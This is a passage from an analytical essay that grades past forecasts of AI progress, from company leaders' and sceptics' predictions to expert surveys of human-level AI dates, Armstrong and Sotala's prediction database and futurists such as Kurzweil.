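Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most, so the typical forecaster underestimated the results by even more. The Forecasting Research Institute had reported a lower score of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems, but that was also well above the forecasts.

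Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also hadn't fully appreciated that when scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

His choice of questions makes the underestimates look more widespread than they were. Four of the five measures had forecasts for the end of 2026, and he was writing in October, when a forecast could already have been exceeded but could not yet have proved too high. Todd's own median of $225 billion for AI revenue in 2026 may still prove too high. Three of the measures also cover mathematics and programming, where progress has been fastest, so the misses are far from independent.

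Some other forecasts from the same period were too high or close to correct. AI Digest's respondents, Pimpale and colleagues, and AI 2027 all overestimated SWE-bench scores for 2025. Epoch AI found that the AI Digest respondents' medians were close on most benchmarks. Those respondents also forecast a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, while Todd, answering months later, expected 32% by the end of 2026. Forecasters did underestimate progress in mathematics and programming, but the claim that almost everyone predicted too little progress depends partly on whose forecasts Todd includes.

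Todd claims that you would have done pretty well if you had read company leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months. In the terms used for AI 2027, that is between 0.33 and 1 times the predicted pace. By contrast, the FrontierMath score that Todd expected in 2030 had almost been reached 13 months after his forecast, roughly four times as fast as he predicted. This supports his view that leaders were closer than panellists, at least on mathematics. But if something forecast for six months takes 18, that is a significant error for a company that planned its hiring around it.

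### What company leaders said, and what happened

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions and counts only one as correct. The misses are claims by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The correct prediction is of the Mathematical Olympiad gold, which the site credits to Yudkowsky. We can learn little from this 20% success rate, because the site chooses the "loudest" predictions and ignores probabilities. Yudkowsky had only put the chance of a gold at 16% or more, which isn't a claim that it would happen.

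In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. He didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant all software, the claim failed, since there was no evidence of anything close to 90% by September. The prediction may have come true at Anthropic only months late. Boris Cherny, who heads the company's programming tool Claude Code and has a commercial interest in it, said informally in January 2026 that "pretty much 100%" of its code was AI-generated, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

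Even a correct forecast about code would be little guide to how much software gets finished. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study in which AI agents produced more code, but people spent the time saved reviewing it. Amodei made a more demanding prediction at Davos in January 2026, when he said AI was six to 12 months away from doing most software engineering from start to finish, which sets a deadline of January 2027. In OpenAI's data for October, AI succeeded at 35% of the staff's research tasks lasting four to eight hours, which suggests that he will be too early again.

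Altman wrote in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Agents found paying users in programming, where the AI Futures Project cites annualised revenue of more than $500 million for Claude Code by September 2025. But Observer reports that AI web browsers from OpenAI and Perplexity struggled to attract users and that a shopping feature tested with Walmart disappointed. The ledger's grade of "missed" is fair for the claim about output, at least for companies in general. The rest is hard to grade because Altman wrote "may". If that means a 50% chance, his Brier score is 0.25 whatever happened.

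Musk wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year". The prediction was wrong on any ordinary reading. At the end of 2025 the best models couldn't solve most of FrontierMath, and Planned Obsolescence reports that Claude first finished the children's game *Pokémon Red* in May 2026. By then, the *Situational Awareness* scorecard listed Musk's date for AGI as the end of 2026. If a forecaster moves the date each time it passes, an eventual success would be weak evidence of good judgement.

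### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton's prediction about radiologists is the most famous failure, but people often misreport it. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", though he added that it might take ten. He was both forecasting what software could do and giving advice about jobs, and the advice failed much more clearly. The ledger cites figures showing that the number of American radiologists rose 17% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and research that found a continuing shortage.

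Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes Hinton's explanation from an interview that June. When reading a scan becomes cheaper, hospitals order more scans. If AI halves the time a radiologist needs per scan and the number of scans doubles, hospitals need as many radiologists as before. Hinton had also based his idea of the job on a former student who only interpreted scans and never talked to patients. He says AI is now replacing that part of the work, with around a hundred approved systems for interpreting scans. Townhall, a conservative outlet, concludes that governments should be wary of regulating AI, but this conclusion doesn't follow from one mistaken forecast about a medical speciality.

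### The sceptics' record

Sceptics have been right about several near-term predictions. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, correctly rejected Musk's 2024 prediction when Musk made it. On 1 January 2025, Gary Marcus predicted that AGI wouldn't arrive that year and that AI agents would be heavily hyped but remain unreliable outside narrow uses. Both predictions held up reasonably well. But AI 2027 also predicted that the agents of 2025 would be impressive in demonstrations and unreliable in practice, so their failures that year don't support a sceptical view of the longer run.

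Skeptics have done worse when claiming that something was impossible or that progress had stopped. In January 2022, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 could answer such questions the following year. Marcus's March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* is hard to grade because it set no date, but less than four months later Minerva raised the record on the MATH benchmark from about 7% to 50%.

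More recently, Marcus called a forecast about mathematics "pure fantasy". According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted in 2025 the kind of progress that AI then made on unsolved problems. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians may need several years to validate the proof, but by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had given such a breakthrough a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

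Marcus hasn't changed his general view. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he writes that predictions of imminent AGI have always been far off the mark. That is true of Musk's predictions, but many of the best-known ones, including Aschenbrenner's and AI 2027's, aren't due yet. LeCun's estimate that human-level AI is about a decade away isn't due yet either.

Bets can settle such arguments more clearly, because both sides have to agree on the terms. In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet a reader that within three years an AI image generator would correctly draw at least three of five complicated scenes, such as a fox wearing lipstick. Three months later he declared victory, then withdrew the claim after readers objected to how he had judged the pictures. He won the bet in 2025 with pictures from a newer model. He was right about the technology and the deadline, but he would have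 recorded a false success in 2022 if he had been the only judge. Marcus has a similar bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, about whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027.

### Capability and disruption

These records fit Hanania's distinction between the prediction that AI will improve very quickly and the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks people who made the first prediction have clearly been right, which makes it more puzzling that growth, employment and daily life have changed so little. Todd had predicted in 2025 that most of the economy would probably continue as normal for a while.

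The usual objection is that disruption takes time. Observer argues that even if AI progress stopped today, the technology already in use would take more than a decade to spread through institutions and labour markets. That may be true, but it is hard to test because a lack of change so far is consistent with a long delay. A long delay also would not make Hinton's advice or Altman's claim correct, since both included dates.

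Kokotajlo points instead to revenue, which has grown faster than AI 2027 predicted and which he regards as fairly direct evidence of what AI can do in the real world. Lifland adds that anecdotes about businesses struggling to use AI deserve little weight compared with the revenue trend. The blogger at Second Thoughts replies that the same revenue is extraordinarily high for such a young technology but very low for systems as capable as the benchmarks suggest. Both readings are reasonable. Annual revenue of $100 billion is about 0.3% of the American economy, so it could double without visibly affecting national growth.

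Revenue also complicates the contrast between capability and disruption, because it is an economic outcome that forecasters underestimated by more than they underestimated most benchmarks. Failed predictions were more often about how people and institutions would respond to AI, such as what hospitals would do with cheaper scans or how China's government would organise its AI companies. Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who argues that people who warn of AI catastrophe treat politics as stable and predictable, and that their forecasts have failed "nearly without exception". AI 2027's record supports Mock on politics but not on technology, where most of its predictions came true on time or late.

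## Long-range predictions and surveys of AI researchers

Most of the predictions graded so far looked one to five years ahead. If AI progress really is easier to predict over the long run, forecasts that looked twenty or fifty years ahead should have been at least as accurate. Computer scientists have been predicting human-level machines since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have already passed.

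### Simon, Minsky and the people nobody quotes

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. Machines still can't do this four decades after his deadline. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later disputed the quotation.

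Alan Turing did better with a more specific claim. In 1950 he predicted that in about fifty years a computer would fool an average questioner 30% of the time in a five-minute conversation. In a 2024 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, so Turing's date was too early by at most about 25 years.

These famous predictions poorly represent what the field believed. In the early 1970s Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions before 1980. Their answers suggest that most computer scientists correctly thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, so averaging them would have given a much better forecast than the one in *Life*.

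### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

By 2018 there were about 1,300 public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The best-known study of such predictions, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities.

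Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of any range, and if someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. This required some guesswork. The *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later revision of the data by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, notes that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, but Armstrong's rule could place them 50 years apart.

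The predictions often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular beliefs about them. They rejected the first, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. They found more support for the second, that people always predict AI is about twenty years away. 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead.

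If human-level AI had a constant chance of arriving of about 3.4% a year, the median date would always be twenty years away, so this pattern does not prove that the predictions are worthless, though people often cite it as proof. The chance of it not arriving between 1950 and 2012 would then be 12%, which is low but not absurd. The fifty-year disagreements are harder to defend, because most of those predictors must be badly wrong whatever happens.

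Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts gave nearly identical predictions, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data had no column for expertise. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used apparently recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, for example, a model or a philosophical argument. Several people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made a mistake.

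Armstrong then compared four occupational groups. The last column of the table comes from AI Impacts, which had cut the data from 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
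| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups differ, though the last two have only six recent predictions each. The difference doesn't show that expertise helps, because people who think general AI is close have a good reason to work on it. The first group would therefore be optimistic even if its members had no special knowledge.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 failed predictions looked much like the rest, and took this as a sign that recent predictions share their flaws. This is weak evidence, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that early predictions with short horizons are therefore overrepresented among the failures.

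People who publicly predict a date tend to be those with more exciting predictions. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that this bias makes the median public prediction too early by less than a decade. This is one reason to prefer surveys, which also reach people who wouldn't have published a date.

### How the wording of a survey moves the date

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed several groups with an interest in AI. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040. Some of those groups had an obvious interest in general AI, so Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts chose a broader sample. They emailed researchers who had recently published at leading machine-learning conferences, and repeated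 the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly the same questions.

The surveys ask about human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other respondents first estimate dates for several occupations and then say when all occupations will be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation machines "could be built" to do it better and more cheaply. The dates at which the combined forecasts reach 50% are:

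| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Years away | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The 2024 figures come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts did not publish them until September 2026. A later calculation put the 2022 survey's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2060.

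If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation they couldn't do. The two dates should therefore be close, but they are 56 to 105 years apart. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the need for companies to deploy the technology before full automation can happen. The wording of the survey doesn't support this, because it covers only whether such machines could be built. A likelier explanation is that people think differently after going through a list of jobs, and that most of them had no settled view to begin with.

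Smaller changes also affect the answers, such as asking for the chance of HLMI by a certain year instead of the year by which it has a certain chance. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts the date by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. The fall in the HLMI date from 2047 to 2042 is smaller than that, but it is still informative because AI Impacts kept the wording nearly constant. However, the framing effect is too large to treat 2042 itself as accurate to within five years.

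Sampling is a lesser worry. The response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 10% in 2024, although in 2023 most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. If those people expect faster progress, a sample with more of them would give an earlier date.

### The 2016 milestones that have come due

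Nobody can yet score a forecast of HLMI for 2042, but the surveys also ask about specific milestones. In 2016, respondents estimated when AI would be able to do 32 things, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. Scott Alexander graded the median dates in a 2023 essay and at first found them astonishingly good. He counted six milestones that AI reached earlier than expected and six that it reached late or had missed. The respondents had expected AI to write a passable high-school history essay in 2023, and he judged that it did so that year. By his count, only one outcome fell outside their 90% range: AI still couldn't beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*.

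That tally makes the forecasts look better than they were. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, gives the date for every milestone, so it is possible to sort them by when the respondents expected them:

| Median date given in 2016 | Milestones | Reached by mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 9 | 4 |
| 2023–2025 | 4 | 1 |
| 2026 | 15 | 6 |
| 2036 or later | 4 | 0 |

AI had reached 44% of the milestones that researchers expected before 2023 and 40% of those they expected in 2026. For milestones expected within ten years, the predicted dates were therefore almost no help in telling which would come first. AI reached only one or two of the nine milestones due before 2023 by the median date, while a calibrated group would expect four or five. If the milestones were independent, a calibrated group would do this badly about 9% of the time. Most of the overdue milestones involved games or physical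 skill.

The distant dates were wrong in the other direction, and by much more. Respondents expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest, in 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, although the problems were already public. Respondents also expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066. AI has since solved hundreds of open problems, and some of those results may already meet that standard. On these questions, the longest forecasts had the largest errors, both in years and as a share of the forecast horizon.

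All this depends on subjective grading. Alexander marks two milestones, transcribing speech and building a 3D model from a video, as reached in one table but not in the other. Without those two, the figure for 2026 falls from six to four.

### Alexander's case against the researchers

Alexander stopped admiring the respondents when he looked at the 2022 survey, which asked about the same milestones. By mid-2023, nine milestones had happened earlier than the new median dates and none had happened later. Eight of the nine fell outside the respondents' 90% ranges.

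He thinks many respondents choose a distance that sounds right, such as six years for something that seems hard but possible, instead of calculating a date. If the milestone is reached in 2022, that answer is correct when given in 2016 but six years too late when given in 2022. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later. It would not have moved if respondents had kept to a fixed date, and would have moved six years if they had kept to a fixed distance. If he is right, the good results from 2016 were partly luck.

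Part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by mid-2023. The nine early milestones also weren't nine separate surprises, because AI had already reached three before the survey and, by Alexander's account, ChatGPT reached five more at once.

His findings on the three milestones already reached are harder to explain away. In 2019, the AI system Pluribus beat top professionals at poker. In 2022, the median respondent expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, eight years later than the 2016 respondents had said. Perhaps the question confused respondents, who assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something that had already happened. But they also put the ChatGPT milestones four to ten years away, when those were only three months off. Many of these researchers evidently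 didn't follow progress outside their own specialities, so it is hard to believe that the 2016 group knew when AI would write school essays.

Alexander gives too little weight to the mathematics questions, which he treats as outliers. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the Putnam moved from 2051 to 2027, and the predicted date for publishable theorems moved from 2066 to 2037. The 2022 respondents were wrong about what AI could do that summer, but they were much closer than the 2016 respondents on these two tasks, which were among the hardest in the survey.

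### Do the revisions look rational?

The median date for HLMI has moved earlier with each revision, by 2 years, then 12, then 5. Under the martingale test, revisions in a predictable direction would be suspicious, but three in a row prove little, since three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. The test also applies to probabilities, so the median dates must be converted first. The 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061, which implies roughly a 34% chance by 2047. The 2023 respondents gave it a 50% chance by 2047. A rational forecast that starts at 34% has up to a 68% chance of reaching 50% at some point, so this increase is quite ordinary.

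The test is also meant for a single forecaster's beliefs, but only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016. The largest revision, in 2023, followed the release of ChatGPT, but AI Impacts also widened the sample that year from two publication venues to six. A 2019 survey was better suited to the test because its team asked the original question again to people who had answered it in 2016, according to a team member's comment on *2022 ai expert survey results*. Its headline date was 2060, on a slightly different definition, which suggests that opinion had barely changed by 2019.

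Metaculus forecasts are another reason for suspicion. One popular question is when an AI will pass a set of tests that includes a university entrance exam, a video game and a long conversation with a judge. According to Alexander, the forecast started at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason, and then fell even further in spring 2022. That last drop followed two papers from Google and DeepMind that, in his view, mostly confirmed what people already believed.

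Suppose, as an illustration that fits the dates, that the implied chance of success by 2040 went from 35% to 60%, back to 40% and then to 70%. By Augenblick and Rabin's measures, the movement would be 0.19 and the fall in uncertainty less than 0.02, though the two should be equal on average. This pattern is consistent with overreaction, although a single question can fail the test by chance and the people forecasting this one changed over time.

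More recently, the researchers' date has moved earlier, while the Metaculus date for AGI moved 28 months later during 2025. If forecasters thought AGI had the same chance of arriving each year, their date would move 12 months later for every year it didn't arrive. The other 16 months must reflect news, second thoughts or a change in who was forecasting.

Forecasters who build explicit models revise their dates too. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI as capable as a human brain, and when someone could afford it. Her median estimate was 2052. Two years later she moved it to 2040, partly because language models had impressed her and partly because she had corrected some inputs and set a less demanding threshold. Scott Alexander had hoped that a model would keep forecasters from being swayed by the mood of the moment, and he was disappointed.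 His own view has also shifted. In 2023 he put AI that can do anything people can do 10 to 40 years away. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 50% chance by 2034 of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which is an easier target.

Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is more credible because it appears across several independent methods. But the methods are only partly independent, because surveyed researchers, Metaculus users and modellers all saw the same few language models, and many of them read one another's forecasts.

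The latest expert panel doesn't fit the trend. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert thought this was 80% likely to happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the date with a 50% chance is around 2057. This is fifteen years later than the researchers' date for HLMI, even though the panel's definition covers only non-physical work. The definition is demanding in other ways, but the comparison shows again how much the date depends on who is asked and how.

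### Kurzweil and other futurists

Professional futurists have made enough dated predictions for others to grade. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five cases, including Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and judged 86% correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by Armstrong rated a little over 40% of Kurzweil's predictions for that year as true or weakly true.

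Armstrong repeated the exercise for the book's predictions about 2019. This time the volunteers rated about a quarter as true or weakly true and more than half as plainly false. Because the same person made both sets of predictions in the same book, this is one of the cleanest available comparisons of ten-year and twenty-year predictions, and the twenty-year ones did clearly worse. Many of the wrong predictions were about how people would use technology, and some of them may still come true late.

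Reviews of other futurists reach conflicting conclusions. In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research graded old predictions by three science-fiction writers and found that Isaac Asimov did best, followed by Arthur C. Clarke and then Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who had commissioned the work, concluded that the record of futurists looked fine, or at least that it gave no strong reason to dismiss long-range forecasting. Later that year Dan Luu reviewed a longer list of well-known futurists and found most of them very inaccurate, including Kurzweil, whose accuracy he put at about 7%.

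The graders disagree partly because they graded different people and partly because they applied different standards. A grader could count a prediction such as "computers will be everywhere in the home" as an impressive hit, an obvious guess or too vague to grade. Kurzweil's score for a single book ranges from 86% to less than half depending on who marks it, so a difference between two futurists marked by different graders means very little. None of these futurists gave probabilities for most of their claims, so their calibration can't be tested.

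### A trend and an arrival date

Kurzweil extrapolated the falling cost of computing, and that kind of forecast has a much better record than his predictions about society. Armstrong and Sotala call Moore's law "a wildly successful prediction". For transistors, Farmer and Lafond's simplest formula gives only about a 2% chance that the price will be higher after a year, and well under 1% after two. Few technologies have such a clear trend, but decades of price data support the method.

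Armstrong and Sotala suggest why general AI is hard to predict. People can forecast progress that comes from steady work and money, which Armstrong and Sotala call grind, because many small efforts average out. They are poor at forecasting when an insight will come, such as the proof of a famous conjecture. Forecasters also learn from feedback, and someone who predicts AGI in 2045 gets none for decades. Many of the predictions in the database extrapolated computing power to the level of a brain without showing that computing power was all that was missing.

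A forecaster could know the trend in computing perfectly and still have little idea when AI will reach a milestone, because the date also depends on how much computing the milestone requires. Erdil's estimate of the computing needed to discover a brain-like learning algorithm spans at least 15 orders of magnitude, and better data on chip prices would not narrow that range. If total computing grows a thousandfold every five years, crossing the range takes 25 years.
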